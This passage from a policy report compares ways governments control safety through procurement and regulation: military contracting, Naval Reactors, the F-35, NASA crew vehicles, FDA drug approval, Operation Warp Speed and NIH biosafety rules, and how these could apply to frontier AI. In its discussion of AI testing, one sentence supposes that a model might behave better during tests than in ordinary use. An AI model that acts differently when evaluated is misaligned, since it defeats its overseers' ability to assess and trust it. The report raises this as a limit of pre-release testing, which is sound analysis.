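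Judge Grant (2022) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases, but that this power belongs first to Congress. In the Procurement Act, Congress let agencies specify what they need from a product or service, and add restrictions only as far as those needs require or another law allows. Grant thought a health rule for workers across whole categories of contracts went well beyond what the Act allows.

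The Ninth Circuit said the mandate used "proprietary" authority, the kind any buyer has, rather than regulatory authority. It said the order would satisfy a looser test, which requires only a close enough link to economy and efficiency in purchasing. The test comes from a 1979 case in which another appeals court let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price standards, much as British ministers had used contracts to enforce their pay policy. Biden rescinded the vaccination order in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit vacated its own ruling as moot that December, according to FindLaw's *Mayes v. Biden*. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

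Of the three mandates, the contractor mandate most resembles the US government's position as a customer of AI labs. On Grant's reading, an agency could more easily require safety tests of the model it is buying than impose a safety rule on all of the lab's research. A regulator that tried to license frontier models under an old statute written for something else would have a similar problem. NHTSA's crash-reporting order also rested on an old statute, but it made a modest demand within the agency's usual field.

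### Funding and regulation compared

| | Funding | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Recipients of the money, and sometimes their other work | Every firm the law covers, including those that want no public money |
| **Speed** | Officials can add an authorised condition to the next award or contract | Quick if a statute already grants the power; otherwise often years |
| **Depth of information** | Can include plans, designs, accounts and test data from the start | What firms must report and inspectors can find; sometimes much more after a violation |
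| **Stage of intervention** | From the choice of project and design onwards | Often after a product is in use; before sale if the law requires approval |
| **Legal durability** | Strongest for authorised conditions on the funded work; most end with the award | Can last until repeal, but courts may strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's powers |
| **If the firm refuses** | It loses the money but can continue with other funding | It risks fines, prosecution or a sales ban, unless it stops the activity or leaves the country |

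## How much safety control does defence procurement give the buyer?

If the US Navy turns down a nuclear submarine, the shipyard cannot sell it to a private buyer and would need the US government's permission to sell it abroad. The value of the shipyard's best alternative, A in the bargaining formula for funding conditions, is then close to zero. A was higher before the shipyard signed the contract, when it could still have put its engineers on other work. A military buyer therefore has to get its safety conditions into the contract at the start, but it can enforce them strictly once the work is under way.

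A defence buyer's control over safety begins with the specification. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), the defence lawyer Anke Allenhöfer argues that the specification stage is the best time to shape military AI, because developers settle the training data, software architecture and means of human oversight early on. Allenhöfer would disqualify any product that fails legal requirements and give extra marks for qualities such as being easy to audit.

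The buyer can then watch the work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause for goods bought at a fixed price, *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), lets officials inspect and test "at all places and times", including during manufacture. Some inspectors work permanently in the contractor's plant. Officials can reject defective goods, and the company must disclose the rejection if it offers them again. Once the government has accepted the goods, it loses most of these rights unless it finds hidden defects or fraud.

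The buyer can also demand cost data. Where there is too little competition or commercial trade to establish a fair price, the company may have to disclose its costs and certify that they are accurate, as Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) explains. This is meant to stop overcharging, but the data can also show how many hours of testing the price includes. For classified work, the company and the staff involved need security clearances, so the government can examine who owns the company and keep particular people off the job.

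Refusing delivery is harder than the contract suggests, because the government, even as the only buyer, often has only one possible seller. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. A year later it began accepting them again, with interim software that did not allow combat use, and withheld about $5 million per aircraft. No comparable American fighter was in production, so the Pentagon could delay deliveries and payments but could hardly stop buying the F-35.

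### How the type of contract changes the buyer's control

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US government purchases. Its Part 15 covers negotiated contracts, which the Pentagon uses to develop most major weapons, and Part 12 covers commercial products. Other transaction agreements fall outside the FAR. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman, compares the three.

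Part 15 gives officials the most freedom to write their own terms on data, transparency and use, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it when buying AI. Under Part 12, officials start from the vendor's usual terms, and the rules limit what they can demand beyond what is customary in the market. An agency can ask for more, but the vendor must agree and will often want more money. Other transaction agreements contain whatever the two sides negotiate. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

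| | Negotiated contract (Part 15) | Commercial purchase (Part 12) | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | The government's requirements | The vendor's customary terms | Open to negotiation |
| **Influence on design** | From the first drawings | Mainly a choice among finished products | Potentially early, if the agreement covers a prototype |
| **Inspection** | During manufacture and before acceptance | Mostly the vendor's own quality checks, then inspection on delivery | As agreed |
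| **Cost information** | Certified data on large contracts without enough competition | Market prices first, with cost data as a last resort | As agreed |
| **Technical data** | Rights depend largely on who paid for development | Usually what other customers get | As agreed |

A government has less control over a product that a vendor first built for other customers, mainly because the vendor has already made the design decisions. Meeting the government's demands also costs the vendor more, since a safety feature that slows the product for everyone could lose it more business than the government's whole contract is worth. The vendor could build a separate government version, but it would then have to test and maintain two products, and would expect the government to pay for the second.

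Agencies can have even less room to bargain when AI is added to software they already use. Tillipman points out that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini often reach agencies as upgrades to existing licences. An official who wants different terms for the AI may have to reopen the agreement for the whole package.

Once the Pentagon has bought something as a commercial product, it usually has to keep buying it that way. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026) requires a contracting officer who wants to return to ordinary negotiated terms to persuade the head of the buying organisation that the earlier decision was wrong or no longer fits. (The administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War since September 2025.) The rule exempts items that the Pentagon treated as commercial only because of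 who supplied them.

Other transaction agreements are harder to rank because they leave both sides free to negotiate terms. An agency with a strong bargaining position can secure test results, inspections and a right to stop the work, while a company with plenty of other customers can limit what the government does with its product. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about such limits.

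### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, has about as much control as a buyer can get. It is part of both the Navy and the Energy Department. The U.S. Code (2023) makes its director responsible for reactor safety, including setting and enforcing the standards that protect crews, workers and the public. The director also oversees training and helps decide who may operate a reactor.

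Private companies still do much of the work. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the office's formal name, two private shipyards build all the nuclear-powered ships and a contractor runs the government-owned laboratories. But headquarters engineers make every major technical decision on design, purchasing, operation and maintenance, and they have representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. Officers spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor before they join a ship, and must later pass an examination set by headquarters. The office also handles disposal, and has sent 144 reactor compartments, with the fuel removed, to Hanford.

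Inspectors pay attention to small faults. GAO (1991) found that the office's field staff carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work in three years. In one month, auditors recorded 199 radiological deficiencies at the Idaho site, nearly all of them minor. Contractors told GAO that they focused on minor problems to avoid major ones.

Naval Reactors says that it has never had a reactor accident, nor a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment, in more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. This is an excellent record, but it cannot rule out a low accident rate. With a constant rate of about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, there would still have been a 5% chance of having none. For the 97 reactors now operating, that rate would mean an accident about every 26 years.

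*Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the whole fleet and its bases released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity into harbours in 2025. It compares this with the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre plot. All three authors work for Naval Reactors, whose director approved the report.

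Outsiders have checked parts of the record. GAO's staff reviewed over 1,700 incident reports from the office's land-based reactors and found no accident that had damaged the fuel. They also took their own air samples for asbestos and invited more than 4,000 workers to report problems. According to Naval Reactors, Johns Hopkins University studied over 370,000 shipyard workers and found no cancer risk linked to radiation. The Environmental Protection Agency's harbour surveys agreed with the Navy's results, but the latest survey is from 2005. GAO's audit is 35 years old and covered laboratories and training reactors rather than ships at sea.

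Much of this checking happened at Naval Reactors' invitation or at the request of Congress. Naval Reactors asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power stations, for advice on designs, but it is exempt from review by the commission and by the board that oversees safety at other defence nuclear sites. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) followed a complaint from a former employee. The auditors found no sign of inadequate safety policies. But in 2011 Naval Reactors had identified several major differences between its practices and the Energy Department's nuclear safety rule, and five years later it had still not dealt with all of them. The rule does not apply to Naval Reactors, so nobody could require it to act sooner.

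The clean record covers only reactors, and two US nuclear submarines have sunk. A naval inquiry concluded that flooding had probably shut down the reactor on USS Thresher in 1963 and left the crew without the power to surface. The office also estimated that cleaning up old contamination at four sites on land would cost $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM* (2026), which covers a later GAO report.

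It is hard to say how much of the safety record comes from the buyer's control, because naval reactors are also small, well funded and run by selected crews, who live beside them and so have their own reason to be careful. Still, other agencies have thought the methods worth copying. NASA (2003) published a study of the office's approach to safety five months after losing the space shuttle Columbia.

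### The F-35's missing technical data

The F-35 programme shows that a government can pay for a weapon and still lack the technical data it needs to maintain it, such as drawings, specifications and repair instructions. Lockheed Martin won the main development contract in 2001, and the United States and its partner countries have paid for most of the work. By law, the US government generally gets unlimited rights to data from work it fully funded, but much narrower rights to data that a company developed at its own expense.

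A buyer with the right to use technical data, such as drawings, receives them only if the contract also orders their delivery. In the F-35's early years, the Pentagon planned to leave most maintenance to Lockheed Martin, so it bought less data than it later needed. In 2014, GAO urged the Pentagon to work out which data it needed and how to get them.

GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55% of the F-35 fleet was able to fly and carry out at least one of its missions that March, far below the targets of 85% to 90%. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. Missing technical data was one cause, along with delays in setting up repair workshops and shortages of spare parts. The lack of data also left military technicians dependent on the manufacturer and less able to diagnose faults or judge its repairs themselves.

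In the 1990s, the Pentagon could have asked several bidders for the data and compared their prices. After it had bought hundreds of aircraft, only one company could supply much of what was missing, which gave that company the stronger bargaining position. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary at the time, said that failing to secure the data had been a serious mistake that he would not repeat with the next fighter. A government can therefore fund an entire project and still lose control over it by leaving one item off the order.

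### Buyer and regulator on the same spacecraft

NASA, a civilian agency, faced a similar choice of contract when buying rides to the International Space Station. It first supported companies through Space Act agreements, its version of other transactions. Under these, NASA could pay for progress and give advice, but could not require a company to meet its safety standards for carrying astronauts. For the final stage, NASA switched to FAR contracts. In 2014 it awarded up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX, and required certification before regular flights.

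The companies owned and operated their spacecraft, but NASA set the safety requirements and reviewed the evidence. One requirement was that the estimated chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission be no more than 1 in 270. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in November 2020, after an uncrewed flight, a test of the escape system and a flight with two astronauts.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, mainly to protect people outside the spacecraft. Since 2004 Congress has largely barred it from setting rules to protect the people on board, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or dangerous near misses. A 2024 law extended the restriction to January 1, 2028. Companies must instead warn private passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent. Supporters of the restriction argue that early rules could lock in poor designs before companies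 have enough experience.

The same model of spacecraft can therefore fly under two different safety regimes. In September 2024 SpaceX flew four private astronauts on the Polaris Dawn mission, and two of them made a spacewalk in a newly designed suit. No federal agency had to certify the suit as safe to wear, although NASA would have insisted on certifying it for its own astronauts. The passengers benefited from much of the work SpaceX had done to satisfy NASA, since it would have made little sense to build a less safe capsule for them. But NASA had no contractual right to inspect what was new on this mission.

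A buyer with extensive rights can still miss problems, as NASA did with Boeing's Starliner capsule. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, the spacecraft wasted fuel because its clock was 11 hours wrong, and it never reached the space station. During the flight, engineers found a second software fault that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide as they separated. A joint review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations. NASA managers conceded that they had put too few people on Boeing's software, partly because they had been watching SpaceX's less familiar methods more closely.

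Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. NASA used its power as the customer to send the capsule home empty that September, although Boeing considered it safe enough to carry the crew. The two astronauts stayed on the station until March 2025, when they returned in a Crew Dragon.

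NASA published its main investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed faulty hardware, gaps in testing and poor leadership at both NASA and Boeing. They also found that NASA had too little insight into Boeing's work, and that NASA's wish for a second company besides SpaceX had affected decisions about risk. NASA used its right under the contract to withhold certification. But its officials also wanted the vehicle to succeed, which made them readier to accept weak evidence during the programme.

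### When the buyer is in a hurry

Starliner supports a broader objection to relying on procurement for safety, which is that buyers may give up safety to get the product sooner. Changes to US defence purchasing in 2025 and 2026 add to this concern. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 staff to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 to independently assess whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

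Congress then loosened the rules on cost information. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Gledhill, 2025) had warned that the annual defence bill would reduce both cost disclosure and testing requirements. The final act, signed in December 2025, raised the threshold for certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts made after June 30, 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect*, 2026).

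A second change in the act goes further for technology companies. It exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors from providing certified cost data, whatever the contract size, and from the government's rules on which costs it will pay, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A company of any size counts as nontraditional if it has had no contract under the full federal cost accounting standards for at least a year, so a frontier lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can qualify. Pentagon buyers could already treat almost anything from such a company as a commercial product, even something with no commercial market, and the Department of War's 2026 rules still allow this.

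Other changes encourage officials to buy this way more often. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says the act expands a fast route for buying innovative commercial products. After a successful purchase, officials can now award a production contract without a new competition, and they no longer need special approval for deals above $100 million. In June 2026 the government proposed rewriting twenty parts of the FAR, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm. OMB (2026) says that concentrating audits on riskier cases already lets officials settle low-risk contracts months faster.

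*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, criticises the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 for treating security authorisations, testing and contracting checks as obstacles and letting a new Barrier Removal Board waive them. The commentary adds that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that would have to decide which checks are safe to drop.

There is a reasonable case for some of these reforms. Soldiers can die waiting for equipment, and a commercial company may refuse defence work if it must first build a special accounting system. Dropping cost rules could even let the Pentagon negotiate for more safety testing instead. That would be a good trade for a product such as an AI model, where the main danger is unlikely to be overcharging. But the Pentagon has also been cutting its testing capacity, which suggests that it is using the reforms to buy faster.

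A buyer can usually waive its own contract terms, and people outside the deal have little power to stop it. Congress gave Naval Reactors some protection from pressure to waive safety requirements by writing the director's authority over safety into law and setting a normal term of eight years, much longer than most military postings. An admiral who wants a submarine at sea next month cannot simply overrule the office. Most defence programmes have no equivalent protection, so the officials in charge can drop safety conditions if they are unwilling to wait for the results.

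## How does drug regulation control products that companies pay to develop?

Drug companies pay for most of the testing of their own new medicines, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a large say in what they test and how, because they can't legally sell a new drug without its approval. The FDA has less reason than a military buyer to accept weak evidence, because it isn't waiting for the product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage.

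### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company usually tests a new drug on animals first. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. The trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the agency can halt a trial later if it proves dangerous. An ethics board must also approve the plan. These rules apply no matter who pays for the trial, whereas the rules for much other research on people apply only to those who take federal money.

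Drug trials normally have three phases (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). Phase 1 usually tests rising doses on fewer than 100 healthy volunteers to look for side effects, so a drug that proves toxic at this stage usually harms dozens of people at most. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to between a few dozen and a few hundred people to see whether it seems to work and what short-term harm it does. Phase 3 tests safety and effectiveness in several hundred to several thousand people, enough to reveal some of the less common side effects.

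The company then submits its trial results and manufacturing data. FDA staff analyse them and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. They also review the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers. The agency inspects factories too, because trial results don't reliably predict the effects of a drug made differently from the one tested.

After approval, companies must report harm linked to the drug. The FDA also monitors other health data and can order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. But it has less leverage than before, since the company is already earning money from the drug. When a trial in 2000 linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, the FDA could not order a new warning and spent more than a year negotiating one with the manufacturer, Merck. In 2007, Congress gave the agency power to require label changes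 and safety studies. Even so, a study of drugs approved in 2008, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### How the FDA got its veto

Congress created most of this system after two disasters. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the FDA did not object in time.

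The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It did not go on sale in the United States in those years because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. But the American company that hoped to sell it had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and several American children were born with the same defects. In 1962 Congress required proof that new drugs work and explicit FDA approval before sale. It also gave the agency much more control over human trials, through which thalidomide had reached American patients.

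### Why the company pays for the evidence

Under premarket approval, a drug company that skips a required trial cannot sell the drug, because it lacks the evidence it must submit to the FDA. The FDA doesn't have to discover the missing trial or prove that the drug is dangerous. A regulator that relies on fines, by contrast, has to catch offenders and may need enormous fines to deter a rich firm from skipping a test.

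A drug company will pay for trials as long as they cost less than the expected profit from approval. If a drug has a 50% chance of approval and would then earn $4 billion over its lifetime, before trial costs, the company would spend up to $2 billion on testing it. In the bargaining formula for funding conditions, the company's best alternative to approval is worth close to zero in the American market, although it could still sell the drug abroad. The FDA can therefore demand far more evidence than most funders could, at little public cost.

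Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs tend to be more profitable than old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company needs to keep getting approvals. They argue that a good reputation with the agency can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the company running the trials profits if they succeed. The FDA tries to counter this by reviewing trial plans in advance and inspecting records, but it still depends on the company for much of what it knows.

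### The FDA's own funding dependence

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge them fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would reach decisions. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion it spent on the programme in fiscal 2025, or 77%. Taxpayers covered the other $399 million, more than the legal minimum of $288 million.

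An individual company can't use these fees to buy a favourable decision. The FDA pools the money and aims to raise 80% of it from annual charges on drugs already approved. The other 20% comes from fees that companies pay when they apply, whatever the FDA later decides.

The industry as a whole has more influence, because Congress must renew the fee law every five years. The current version expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA is already negotiating its replacement with companies, patient groups and others, according to the industry association BIO (2026). If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose most of its drug-review budget. At the end of fiscal 2025, it had reserves for about eleven and a half weeks of fee-funded work. Companies also want reviews to continue, so letting the system collapse would hurt them, but they can bargain over deadlines and procedures.

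BIO maintains that the fees do not change safety standards or force the agency to take shortcuts. The legal test for approval is indeed the same, but it is harder to determine whether deadlines affect how reviewers apply it.

The fees almost certainly made reviews faster. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard applications for new kinds of drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000. Withdrawals are too rare for such a small difference to prove much.

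The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found stronger evidence of a problem in a 2008 study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons or receive a serious warning than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the result. In the same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while any additional safety problems had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

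Speeding up reviews may therefore have helped patients overall, even if rushing before a deadline led to some bad approvals. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing approval. In the first round of review, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal 2024, according to its preliminary figures.

Fees have not protected the FDA from political decisions about its staff. The 2025 restructuring of the health department eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20% of the agency's workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025).

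### Operation Warp Speed: both levers at once

In 2020 the US government funded some COVID-19 vaccines and also decided whether companies could sell them. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments, had committed about $13 billion by the end of that year to develop, make and distribute vaccines. Moderna and Pfizer both developed messenger RNA vaccines, but their deals with the government were very different.

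In April 2020, Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, signed a $483 million development contract with the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a health department agency. Later additions raised the total to about $1.4 billion, according to *Sharing the NIH-Moderna Vaccine Recipe* (Rizvi, 2021), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

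Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's scientific head, told WGCU (2021) that Pfizer refused development money but wanted an assured market for a vaccine that worked. The online encyclopedia article *Operation Warp Speed* reports that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to spare his scientists the bureaucracy of reporting to the government and agreeing with it how to spend the money. Pfizer could turn the money down because it had plenty of its own. In July 2020 it accepted an order for 100 million doses at $19.50 each, which the government would pay for only if the FDA authorised or approved the vaccine.

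Pfizer's vaccine still benefited from some public money. The German government funded Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, and the vaccine used a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein that US government scientists had helped to design.

The contract with Moderna, BARDA's *Development of an mRNA Vaccine for SARS-CoV-2*, let officials follow the work closely and gave them some control over it. They held a call with the company every two weeks and could ask for daily updates. Slaoui later said, "We held Moderna by the hand on a daily basis." Up to four officials could attend Moderna's meetings with the FDA. If they raised concerns about a draft FDA submission, Moderna had to revise it to address them before sending it. The company also had to give them unredacted copies of FDA inspection reports. Large subcontracts needed BARDA's approval. BARDA also reviewed progress at several points to decide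 whether to continue, and it could order work to stop.

The work plan included a rat study of risks to pregnancy and animal experiments to check whether the vaccine could make the disease worse. The government received unlimited rights to data that the contract paid for, but not to certain information Moderna had developed at its own expense. Rizvi argues that these rights allowed the government to share instructions for making the vaccine on a commercial scale. The categories of private information are blacked out in the public version of the contract, so outsiders cannot easily check Rizvi's claim.

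The government had much less claim on Pfizer's work. The company owned all the data it generated, and its contract expressly ruled out march-in rights, according to NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*. The health department replied that it was not entitled to the results because it had not funded Pfizer's research.

Moderna did not always do what its funder wanted. In July 2020 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the company had been slow to deliver its trial plans and had resisted advice from government scientists. The scientists wanted to closely monitor oxygen levels in volunteers who caught COVID-19, which could reveal dangerous complications. Moderna preferred to leave this to the volunteers' doctors but eventually agreed to some monitoring. The sources said the disputes helped delay the large trial by more than two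 weeks. Moderna acknowledged differences of opinion but denied any missteps. The government could have cut off the company's funding, but that would have set back one of the leading vaccines during a pandemic.

One source also told Reuters that Moderna had wanted a lower effectiveness threshold than the FDA finally set. Moderna and Pfizer both had to accept the FDA's threshold, which was at least 50%. The agency later asked for about two months of safety data on at least half the volunteers after their last dose. This second requirement made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and the White House reportedly resisted it. Both vaccines proved about 95% effective in their trials, and the FDA authorised them for emergency use in December.

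By funding Moderna, the government got earlier information, influence over the details of the trials and rights to some of the data. But it held Pfizer to the same safety standard without funding its vaccine's development. The purchase order gave Pfizer another reason to meet that standard, since the company would not be paid for a vaccine that failed it. Two companies are too few to show which arrangement is safer, but they show that a government can impose a demanding test on a company that has turned down its development money.

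### Would this work for AI?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug approval. The White House then appeared to back away from the idea, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). The idea has since returned in a draft Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

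Drug approval works partly because regulators can judge a drug for a defined use, which may not be possible with an AI model. The FDA approves a drug for a purpose such as lowering blood pressure and weighs its risks against that benefit. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but they are trained professionals whom patients can sue. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and search for security flaws, and no single trial could weigh the benefits and risks of everything people do with it. A regulator could instead test for a short list of dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. That would be more practical, but the regulator would no longer weigh risks against benefits as the FDA does.

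Drug trials also measure outcomes that doctors understand. Researchers know how to detect liver damage and can compare how often it occurs in people who took the drug and people who didn't. The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency in this way. Developers can have experts try to make a model misbehave, but Carpenter and Ezell note that such tests tend to find dangers that someone has already imagined. They compare these tests to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Tests are still useful for showing whether a model can do something dangerous, even if they don't give a probability of harm.

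A third assumption is that most of the harm comes after release. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. But thieves could copy the weights of an unreleased AI model and use it at once, so a check just before release could come too late. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether companies should need approval for a large training run or for the data centre where it takes place. This would resemble the FDA's control over human trials, which Congress strengthened after American doctors had given patients thalidomide before its approval. The requirement might also be fairly easy to enforce, because few companies can afford the enormous computing power needed to train a frontier model.

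Finally, a drug stays the same after approval, and factory inspections help keep it that way. Developers often update AI models, and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools. A regulator that had to approve every change would be overwhelmed, but if no change needed approval, a company could win approval for a cautious model and then alter it. The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem with medical devices that use AI. It had authorised more than 800 of them by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). The agency can now approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. This works best when the maker can predict the changes and test their effects on a particular medical task.

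Supporters of an FDA for AI accept that it would not copy the drug regulator exactly. *Certified Safe* argues that approval rules deserve serious consideration, but sets out steps governments should take before applying them to frontier models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites growing calls for scrutiny before release as the background to its study of the agency. Experience with drugs supports their case in one important respect, since control over sales makes rich companies produce evidence at their own expense. Funding the regulator need not be a problem either, because the FDA's whole drug-review programme costs about a tenth of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026.

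Opponents argue that delay does harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on Substack, says the FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. It cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Such estimates are possible because trials eventually showed how much the drugs helped. Delaying an AI model could also do great harm, but that harm would be about as hard to measure as the model's risks. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that mandatory vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition. The worry about competition is plausible, since a large lab can afford a long review more easily than a new one can.

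The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use an approval system to punish companies they dislike, and sees a greater danger when people use the product to express themselves. This objection deserves particular weight because drug regulation is effective for the same reason it can be abused. A company that needs approval for every new product has good reason to please the regulator, whether the regulator wants a better safety trial or a political favour. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions and appeals to the courts would make abuse harder, but a lab whose model might be out of date within months would seldom have time to wait for a ruling.

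## What happens in biology when safety rules bind only grant holders?

The FDA's veto covers anyone who wants to sell a drug in the United States, but most laboratory biology never produces a drug. The main US safety rules for this research apply only to institutions that take federal grants, such as universities, so they don't bind a company without one. Biologists have worked under this arrangement since 1976, long enough to see how people outside the rules behave and how hard it is to extend the rules to them.

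### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert a gene from one species into the cells of another, usually bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They called the combined material recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended going ahead with most of the work behind suitable barriers. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that an NIH committee began turning their conclusions into rules the day after the conference.

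NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory up to airtight cabinets with built-in gloves. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of Congress, explained in 1981 that NIH could punish a violation by cutting off money for the project or for every project at the institution. But the first version of the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies soon made the same demands of the scientists they funded, but companies that paid for their own research had no grant that the government could withdraw.

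Politicians saw the gap at once. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways of getting everyone to follow the guidelines. A committee of federal agencies reviewed existing laws and concluded in March 1977 that covering all the research would require a new one. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* described legislation covering industry laboratories as "impending". By Talbot's count, members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to halting the research completely until someone had assessed the risks. One major bill got through committee in each chamber, but neither reached the floor in 1977 or 1978.

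Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that legislators lost their enthusiasm after scientists and their organisations appealed strongly against the bills, some of which carried heavy penalties. Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules. Meanwhile, the danger was starting to look smaller. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a pathogen. In 1980, a senator proposed a much milder law, requiring only that people outside the guidelines notify the health department of their work, but Congress took no action on that either.

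Some cities and states passed their own laws. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to pause their riskier experiments while a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the city allowed the research to resume, largely under the NIH guidelines, which now had the force of local law. In 1978 Britain used its workplace safety law to make every laboratory, public or private, notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work.

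### Why companies went along

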